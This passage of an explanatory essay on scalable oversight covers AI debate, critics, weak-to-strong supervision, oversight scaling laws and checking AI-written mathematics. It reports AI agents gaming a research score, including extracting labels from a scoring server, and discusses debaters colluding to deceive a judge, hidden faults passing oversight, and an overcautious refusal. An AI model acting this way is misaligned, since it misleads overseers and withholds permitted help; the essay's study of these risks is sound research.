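Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the level of the ordinary runs. The judge was again more reliable under debate than under RLAIF. But an instruction in a prompt is a mild test, because a model gains nothing by protecting the instruction from training. A model with a hidden aim could have Alice and Bob cooperate to deceive the judge. The post accompanying the paper acknowledges that debate gives an accurate signal only if both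 sides try to win.

To see whether the players were still learning, the researchers matched each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both improved at first and then levelled off, Alice by about 40% of the way through training. This is a weaker version of UK AISI's proposed test for exploration hacking, which freezes one debater while the other continues to train. It can show that the players have stopped finding better moves, but it can't reveal good moves that neither has tried. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off below the level achieved with the answer key.

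### Does the critic need training?

A fixed critic would need far less computing power and memory than a trained opponent. Debate took more training steps than RLAIF to reach its peak, and using separate models for the two roles would double the memory needed. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues replaced Bob, the opponent, with a critic that did not learn, and did no better than RLAIF. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. By contrast, they report that Gould and colleagues found in 2026 that adding critiques improved accuracy, but that also optimising the critic through self-play added little.

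The methods may explain the difference. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating several responses and choosing the best, which limits the solver to responses the original model might already write. Reinforcement learning can teach the solver behaviour that the original model would almost never produce, and a fixed critic, like the fixed opponent in Irving's Go example, may handle that behaviour badly. If so, the trained critic would have an advantage only after long training, when reward hacking is also worst.

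The judge in debate training is still fixed, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. One debater, Bob, is meant to expose attempts by the other, Alice, to exploit those flaws, but he can exploit them too.

Prover-verifier games make the solver more responsible for making its work easy to check. As Elasky and colleagues describe the method, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. In the payment example, the agent would have to present its change so that a weak checker could follow why no account can be charged twice. The training targets clear reasoning more than true conclusions. Asking for numbered steps worsened the results in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, so a tidy format alone is probably not enough to make a solution easier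 to check.

### Whether critics are a payoff of the debate programme

Critics are directly connected to the early proposals. Saunders and colleagues trace the idea of using AI to help human evaluators to amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. McAleese and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, describe a critique as the first step of recursive reward modelling. Leike, who proposed that method in 2018, co-wrote both papers. The proposals also gave the researchers a standard of success, which was whether a person judged better with the critic than without it. If the researchers had wanted only better code, they could have left out the person and let the model correct itself.

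On the other hand, companies that sell coding assistants had strong reasons to build automatic reviewers anyway. Researchers were already applying deep learning to code review by 2018, and others developed self-criticism as a way to improve models' answers. In the CriticGPT experiments, ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did when it was simply asked to review the code. Much of the benefit therefore came from general progress in language models. A single critic also doesn't need the distinctive features of debate, which are an opponent trained to win and arguments that continue until the judge can settle them.

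Critics would probably have appeared at about the same time without the 2018 proposals, though perhaps with less attention to whether they help people judge. They are good evidence that assisted oversight is useful for today's systems, but weak evidence that debate can supervise much stronger ones. The reduction in reward hacking is better evidence for debate itself, because it came from training a model to win against an opponent, but so far it is a research result on mathematics problems with known answers.

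To show that critics or debate improve training, a developer could train three otherwise identical coding agents at equal cost, one with a grader alone, one with a fixed critic and one with a trained opponent. Experts would then look for faults that the graders and tests had both missed. For open-ended work with no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and having a more powerful judge, kept out of training, score the results. This method works only while a more powerful judge exists, so it could support using debate on today's models but not on the most capable system of its time.

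## Weak-to-strong supervision: training a strong model on weak labels

Critics and debate are meant to make the judge's verdicts more accurate. In weak-to-strong supervision, the developer trains a model on verdicts that contain mistakes and aims for it to do better than those labels. In the payment example, the developer trains a model on the reviewers' approvals and rejections, even though the reviewers sometimes approve code that charges a customer twice. A model pretrained on a great deal of code may already be able to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. If so, it only has to learn from the labels that the developer is asking about safety.

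### The experiment and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human reviewers and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
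3. The researchers train a large model, the student, on those labels alone.
4. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.
5. They test all three models on examples with known answers.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

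PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the mistakes in its labels. Scores of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, so PGR is hard to interpret without the three scores.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, on chess puzzles where the model had to find the best first move, and on reward modelling, where it had to predict which ChatGPT answers people had preferred.

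| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student on PGR | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rose | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Fell | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Extra training on the conversations |

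Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, although the training did not explicitly encourage this. But they did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Plain training penalises the student for departing from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, probably because their own answers were less reliable.

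Bootstrapping replaces one large capability gap with several smaller ones, as recursive reward modelling does with its chain of assistants. The smallest model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels data for the next. With two intermediate models, accuracy on chess kept rising as the final student grew, whereas with plain training it had levelled off. Bootstrapping produced small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modelling.

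Training the student to predict the text of the conversations first, without the human preferences, did help on reward modelling, raising PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. No method worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues described theirs as proofs of concept, not as something to deploy.

### When the student copies mistakes

A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly would have a PGR of 0. Training pushes the student toward copying those answers, so the gains depend on it not fitting the labels completely. On reward modelling, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language datasets, but, as with RLAIF, a developer can't find that moment without correct labels.

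Two supervisors with the same accuracy can also produce very different students. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with equal numbers of errors in different places. Students often kept improving when the labels were flipped at random, because the errors had no pattern to learn, but they quickly picked up the pattern when the labels of the longest examples were flipped. A reviewer who approves every change that passes its tests also makes errors with a pattern, and a capable model can learn to predict those approvals.

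### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues point out that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the students in their experiments imitated a small model's errors. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but that trend may not continue with models trained on enough human text to predict a reviewer's judgment. To test the effect of easy imitation, the researchers added the supervisor's label to every prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

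They also point out that current models learned the tasks from human text. For example, the pretraining data very likely included questions much like those in the science dataset, along with good answers. No text would contain examples of a skill that no human has, so such a skill may be harder to elicit through training.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a partial check in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervises models pretrained on images without labels. These students recovered about half of the gap between AlexNet's performance and their own when trained on correct labels (a PGR of around 0.5), so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen correct answers in pretraining. However, people can recognise what is in those images, so the test doesn't involve a superhuman skill.

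### Why a student can outperform its teacher

Since real supervisors make patterned errors, a theory has to explain why students don't simply learn the pattern.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find the explanation in pretraining. In their mathematical model, the student has to find one correct direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction can't find it, even with correct labels. Pretraining starts the student close enough that training pulls it toward the correct direction despite the supervisor's mistakes. As training goes on, the upper bound on the student's squared distance from the correct direction moves toward

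7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

Here δ sets the size of the training steps, G the amount of random noise, μ the strength of the pull toward the correct direction, and φ the supervisor's systematic bias. A developer can reduce the first term by taking smaller steps. But φ is a property of the supervisor, so more training on the same labels doesn't reduce it, and it limits how much the student can improve. Halving φ would cut the second term to a quarter. That limit is a reason to combine weak-to-strong supervision with critics or debate, which are meant to remove errors that reviewers share.

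Yao and colleagues then tested 154 snapshots of the open model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot on preference labels from a supervisor with about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later snapshots beat it, and then their accuracy fluctuated around a plateau. Snapshots did best when a simple linear classifier could already predict the right answers from their internal activity. The mathematical model greatly simplifies pretraining, and the tests covered only helpfulness and harmlessness, but both support the view that the labels draw out a skill the strong model already has.

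An earlier result from Burns and colleagues fits this account. A linear classifier trained on correct labels could read 72% of the answers from a large model's internal activity. This rose to 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model's own outputs were less accurate.

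*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a similar result for small two-layer networks. Pretraining gives the student an approximate direction for a skill, and training on weak labels then moves it to the exact one. The student largely keeps its other skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can damage closely related ones. The paper tests the result only on synthetic data.

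A student may also outperform its teacher for reasons other than pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that in linear regression, a student can beat a teacher of the same ability if the number of weak labels is within a certain range. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. The paper cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models showed the same problem with too many labels. A developer who responds to poor results by collecting more labels from the same reviewers could therefore make the student worse.

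It is hard to tell from the labels alone which of these situations applies. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the supervisors' largest errors, and 6 when it can and so inherits them. Li and Cai prove, for a simple class of students, that unlabelled data can't always distinguish such cases. In the worst case, a developer without correct labels can do no better than chance at judging whether the student has beaten its supervisor, though a small number of correct labels can be enough to tell.

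### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Most tests of weak-to-strong supervision use new examples from the same dataset used for training, but a deployed reward model has to judge many other kinds of request. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) therefore trained students on one human preference dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The supervisors had one to two billion parameters, and the students had eight billion.

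Gains on the original dataset often shrank or disappeared on other datasets. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that data but by only 0.52 on the RAIL dataset. Another method, SEAM, has the strong model write reasons before the weak model chooses a label. In one case, its student beat the supervisor by 6 to 10 points on two unfamiliar datasets but fell almost 16 points below it on the original one.

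Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student away from general features it learned in pretraining. If so, the protection that Awano and Suzuki proved for small networks doesn't extend to these reward models. Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representations move too far from those of the pretrained model. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar helpfulness dataset.

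The study also shows a flaw in PGR, which can be very large when the supervisor and the ceiling score almost the same. One student had a PGR of 15.4 on its own dataset and still failed to transfer to another. A student would get that PGR if it scored 1.23 points above the supervisor and the ceiling were only 0.08 points above the supervisor. Le and colleagues therefore also report the difference between the student's and supervisor's scores.

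### Eliciting skills without copying weak labels

If the student already has the skill, copying a weaker model's answers may be a poor way to draw it out. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that training that rewards a student for matching a weak teacher can at best reproduce the teacher. According to the overview in *Allspark* (2026), several recent methods instead transfer to the student the change that training produced in the weak model.

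*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between a small model's outputs before and after training, adds it to the large model's own outputs, and trains the large model toward the result. Training on mathematics alone raised the large model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 38.9 to 56.5. But the trained small model had scored 51.8, so the "weak" teacher started well ahead of its student. The method is useful now because it lets a developer reuse training that takes less compute on a small model, but it doesn't solve the oversight problem, because the developer still needs a reliable way to train the small model. On-policy reverse distillation also relies on a program that checks the student's answers.

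Other methods need few or no labels. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did well on many of the language datasets when given only a question or a few solved examples. Developers can also train a model to be consistent without knowing which answers are better, for example by rewarding it for preferring the same answer when two answers swap places. But a model can be consistently wrong, or consistently answer a different question, such as which answer a reviewer would like. A few labels, even unreliable ones, can help to choose between these possibilities.

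### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic used weak-to-strong supervision to test whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. It chose this problem partly because PGR gives a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the experiment, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

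The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They could share findings and code, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

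The comparison doesn't show how good the agents are relative to people given the same task. The human researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, worked far more hours in total, and could check their scores on the test data any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of development.

The results on tasks that the agents hadn't worked on are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. On code, the best human-tuned method reached about half that. Another of the top methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

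One method, with a PGR of 0.93, made little use of the weak labels at first. It searched the student's internal activity for a signal that reversed when the two answers swapped places. Such a signal separates the better answer from the worse one but doesn't show which is which, so the method chose the interpretation that agreed with the weak labels more often. It then gave more weight to examples where the signal and the weak label agreed, and trained the student to be confident and consistent.

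#### The method tried on Claude

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The method corrects the weak labels before training on them, and it had a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment.

1. The untrained student compares each pair of answers several times, with different wording and with the answers in both orders.
2. The method estimates how reliable the weak label is for each kind of example.
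3. It combines the two sources by Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible label.
4. The student trains on these probabilities, and its new answers help to correct the labels again.

Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the weak label favours B, and such labels are right 65% of the time. The revised chance for A is

(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 68%,

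so the method overrules the label. If the student gives A only 52%, the revised chance is about 37%, and the label stands.

In production, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The best version gained 0.5 points, within the range of chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model could do, since they asked it to choose between A and B without letting it reason first. Anthropic's post describes this method as the agents' most effective, but another scored higher in the technical report. The approach that reached 0.97 may therefore do better in production, or it may depend even more on the small models the agents developed it on.

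#### How the agents gamed the score

Several agents found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which model had written each program and used that model's track record as a clue. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose.

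None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. That was possible because people could still understand the agents' methods, but Wen and colleagues expect future agents to produce ideas that are harder to check.

### A training method, a measure, or both

Burns and colleagues proposed weak-to-strong supervision as a way to train models beyond the level of their supervisors and to measure progress toward that goal before superhuman systems exist. The measure is already useful because researchers can apply it to any pair of models and any task with known answers, without the human participants that sandwiching requires.

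It could also show whether critics and debate improve training. Researchers could have a weak judge label the same data with and without a debate, train a student on each set of labels, and compare the students. McAleese and colleagues considered a similar comparison too expensive for CriticGPT, but it would cost much less with small models. Researchers would need to use data that neither they nor their agents had used in development. They would also have to check for particular faults separately, because PGR is an average, and a student could recover 97% of the gap and still miss every double charge.

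Weak-to-strong supervision has had much less success as a method for training today's models. In 2023, Burns and colleagues suggested the practical milestone of training GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision only from a GPT-3-level model. Success would make alignment cheaper, since developers could use fewer human labels. They also argued that if the research never proved useful on current models, this would be a sign that it was on the wrong track. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a first test of whether the method helps current models, found no clear gain, but it tested only one idea with one simple way of scoring, which is too little to settle the question.

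The original plan was to use the method around the handover, to align the first model capable of automating alignment research. Burns and colleagues listed four conditions this would require, without claiming that they hold by default. The pretrained model must not already have hidden goals, and concepts such as honesty must come naturally enough to it that training can draw them out. The model must also be only moderately superhuman, perhaps with no more than 10,000 times its supervisor's effective compute. Finally, progress must be gradual enough to leave time to use the method. Anthropic hopes that better methods could help train agents to evaluate research that has no clear score, which would be most valuable around the handover.

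Developers couldn't calculate PGR for superhuman systems because they would have no correct labels for training the ceiling model. Li and Cai's result suggests that a few trustworthy answers could replace PGR in some cases, but people might not have even those for the hardest questions. Unlike a debate, which at least gives the judge an argument to examine, a student trained on weak labels gives only an answer, which could be the truth or an accurate prediction of what its supervisor would have said.

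## Whether results on today's models predict oversight of superhuman ones

Weak-to-strong experiments use a small model in place of the human supervisor because nobody can yet test how well humans supervise a superhuman model. Every scalable oversight experiment makes a similar substitution, and each leaves out part of what would make a superhuman system hard to supervise.

### What stands in for a superhuman system

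| What researchers do | The gap this creates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a text from the judge | The debaters know facts that the judge doesn't | The judge could understand the text after reading it |
| Use a weaker model as judge | The judge reasons less well than the debaters | People can still follow what both models write |
| Train on weak labels | The labels contain errors that the student could avoid | Future models may copy human errors more easily, and may have skills that no human text contains |
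| Tell a model to deceive | The model works against its overseer | A model with an aim of its own might behave well in every test |

Hiding information from the reviewer is probably the weakest way to imitate the gap between a human and a superhuman model. If a reviewer hasn't read the 3,000 changed lines in a payment service, a debater can quote the line that matters. But if the change is safe only because of a principle that no engineer has ever learned, a quotation won't be enough, and the debater would have to teach the principle to a reviewer who may be unable to follow it.

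Researchers score most experiments against known answers, so they learn little about questions that no person can answer, however wide they make the gap between two models.

### Success rates as the gap widens

Most studies test a few pairings of judge and debater. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for a trend across many. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. Each model played both roles, and for each role it received a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The ratings give the overseer's chance of winning:

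P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. If two models' scores were 400 points apart, people would prefer the stronger model's answer in about ten of every eleven votes.

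| Game | The overseer's task | Which role gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player in six who is secretly an enemy | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

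Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. As the gap grows, the success rate falls further in the other games and settles near 50% in debate.

Debate seems to work better when the overseer improves. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, more capable judges were more accurate. This is hard to interpret, since they may simply have known more of the answers. More capable debaters did not mislead judges more often, which Engels and colleagues expected because debaters work against each other. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked as intended, and those that worked were no harder to notice.

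Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates in the table from straight lines fitted to the ratings, rather than observing them directly. Their summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists 14 models whose general scores run from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. A 400-point gap is wider than that, so the calculation extends the lines beyond those models and assumes, without testing, that the trend continues. The opponents were also deceptive only because a prompt told them to be.

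### Nested oversight

The estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Recursive reward modelling relies on a similar chain.

A chain of oversight works only if every step succeeds. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 59% of the time. A chain with fewer steps has fewer chances to fail, but each overseer then has to supervise a model further beyond its own ability.

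Suppose the target is 400 Elo points above the first overseer, both roles gain equally from general capability, and an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 97% of the time. The Elo formula then gives the following results.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 200 points | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 80 points | 95% | 79% |
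| 10 | 40 points | 96% | 68% |

Two steps are best in this example. But if the overseer wins only half its contests against an equally capable opponent, splitting the gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Engels and colleagues found more generally that a single step appears to be best when the opponent has the advantage at equal capability. A developer who wants a long chain therefore first needs a form of oversight in which the overseer reliably beats equally capable opponents.

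Even a good chain falls well short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours. For a five-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

The multiplication also treats the steps as independent. If the second model hides a fault and passes inspection, it then oversees the third model and may approve it despite the same fault. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors build up or cancel out, and their games covered only single steps.

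### Irving's case for a break at human level

Irving expects a sharp change around human ability, which would make trends below that level a poor guide to what happens above it. He argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that the good behaviour of current models is limited evidence about superhuman ones, because developers trained current models on tasks where people could tell good work from bad. Once people can't, models have to supply more of their own training signal.

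Irving thinks a model that starts close enough to good behaviour might reward itself for the right things and move closer still, while one that starts slightly off might reward itself for slightly wrong things and drift further each round. He doesn't know which will happen, and he thinks some training methods may lead to bad behaviour wherever the model starts.

Some failures also can't fully appear yet. Obfuscated arguments need many steps, but current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Experiments with today's models are therefore unlikely to produce the problem at full strength, and a good result doesn't mean that the protocol has solved it. These experiments may also miss benefits that appear only in longer debates.

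Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. That training did not carry over when the team also trained it to write poetry. It remained careful about facts but readily wrote racist poems.

### The case that the trend continues

The main reply is that more capable models are better at generalising, or carrying learned behaviour over to new situations. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, suggested that a much more capable model would not make Sparrow's mistake. According to Irving, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, similarly believed when both worked at OpenAI that if a model was trained on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled up, the good behaviour would carry over. Some experiments support this view. Larger models were better at criticising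 their own summaries, and larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes.

Irving accepts that better models may generalise better but would not rely on it. He mentions that Claude Fable, a 2026 model, refused a question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. The failure was annoying but not dangerous, and it is little evidence of whether such errors are becoming rarer.

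Developers can also move toward superhuman models in steps, checking each generation before using it to check the next. If problems grow gradually, this gives developers time to notice and correct them.

That is nested oversight with people as the first overseers, and it is weakest at the first model that is more capable than every available person. People can test how well that model checks work at their own level, but they have to assume that it remains reliable on work above that level. Earlier tests would reveal a fault that grows steadily, but not one that appears only when people can no longer follow the work. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of fault to expect, and tests on work that people can easily check can't settle it.

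However, AI reaches human level at different times in different areas, and in some it already does better than most of the people who would have to check it.

### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no such proof.

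The capability gap hardly matters where a Lean proof exists, because Lean applies the same rules to every proof, however persuasively it is argued. The judge in the debate theorem similarly settles questions far beyond its own ability by checking small steps. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that requiring AI to write in such a language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

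Even when a computer has checked a proof, people still have to confirm that it checked the right thing. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about equations for fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that its Lean code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, so no computer had verified the argument in the paper. The same problem arises in software, where a formal proof that a payment service never charges twice is useful only if its definition of a charge includes retries.

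The results without Lean proofs put mathematicians in much the position that scalable oversight is meant to address. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and two papers built on it, and revised 14 others (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's later article, relying on *Scientific American*, credits experts. The difference matters because an internal audit may have used the company's own models.

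Checking the rest is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had covered only ten research problems, and even then the company said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

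The evidence so far gives some support to both sides. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, quality did not collapse once the work became hard to check. A sign error is also an ordinary mistake that doesn't suggest deception. But the withdrawals don't give an error rate, because so many manuscripts haven't been fully checked. The record of the Lean-checked results doesn't carry over to the others either, since some of those may lack a Lean proof because they are wrong.

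OpenAI has also withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. That standard is less safe because AI is also becoming unusually good at convincing people.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

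These debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After further coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment on charity donations, AI raised about 21 pence more per pound than a neutral chat did, and professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more than the neutral chat.

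AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how much they felt the other side had made things up.

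This result counts against any method that relies on a person hearing one AI and deciding whether to believe it. The study did not test debate, because each persuader argued alone for an assigned side, as a consultant does. An opponent might have exposed the false claims or added 37 more claims for the listener to sort through. The proposals also had no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion was not necessarily an error, and nobody asked the participants to judge carefully.

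The effect of the length limit is encouraging. Kenton and colleagues needed a similar limit to stop critics from overwhelming an AI judge. A developer could easily impose one on systems that report to human reviewers, though with the same drawback for honest explanations. Waiting may also help, because a reviewer normally gives a verdict straight after reading the arguments, when AI's effect is strongest. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, that effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

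### What would count as early evidence

We already face part of the superhuman case, because some AI work is too advanced for most of the people who might check it, and AI can out-argue the best human debaters in writing. But specialists can still find errors in AI-written mathematics, and the models that out-argued the debaters were following instructions. Nobody has yet had to supervise a system that is better than every expert and also trying to mislead them.

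The manuscripts could be used to test oversight on problems that don't yet have an answer key. Mathematicians could judge proofs that have not been formalized in Lean, some working alone and others with a critic or a debate, and record their verdicts. Later Lean proofs would confirm many of the results. Sandwiching needs experts who already know the answers, but this test could work even if nobody knew them when the mathematicians gave their verdicts.

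A missing Lean proof doesn't show that a result is false. The company Math, Inc. told Scientific American that it could not yet formalise proofs in many areas of mathematics because Lean still lacks the building blocks. Researchers could get cases that are certainly wrong by taking manuscripts with Lean proofs and planting errors in the written versions.

If a critic or debate made judges more accurate, that would be early evidence that the method works beyond the judges' own ability. The evidence would be stronger if the gain held as the model writing the proofs improved while the judges stayed the same. If the gain shrank or the judges became more confident without becoming more accurate, Irving's view would look more likely.

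Debate needs two further tests. The first would have two of the strongest persuaders debate each other on questions with known answers, with no length limit, and compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy after hearing only one persuader. The second would check whether accuracy keeps rising over ten or twenty turns. Extra turns have rarely helped so far, and until they do, experiments can't test the long arguments on which both debate's promise and its best-known failure depend.

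Mathematics is a favourable place to test these oversight methods because a computer can often check whether a proof is valid. A method that failed there would be hard to trust with alignment research, where no program can check whether an experiment was fair. Success in mathematics would be weaker evidence than failure, since a model that wanted to mislead people would gain little from a false theorem.

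## When researchers expect these methods to pay off

Researchers who agree about what the experiments found still disagree about when oversight methods will be most useful. Some expect the main benefit within the next few generations of models, and others expect it around the handover. Irving and his colleagues at Resolution want methods that still work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about such systems for two decades, doubts that anyone will develop such methods in time. Whether a method helps also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, because one that needs ten more years of research will be too late if superintelligence is three years away.

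### Better graders for the next few generations

Paul Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few model generations, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises this view from a November interview.

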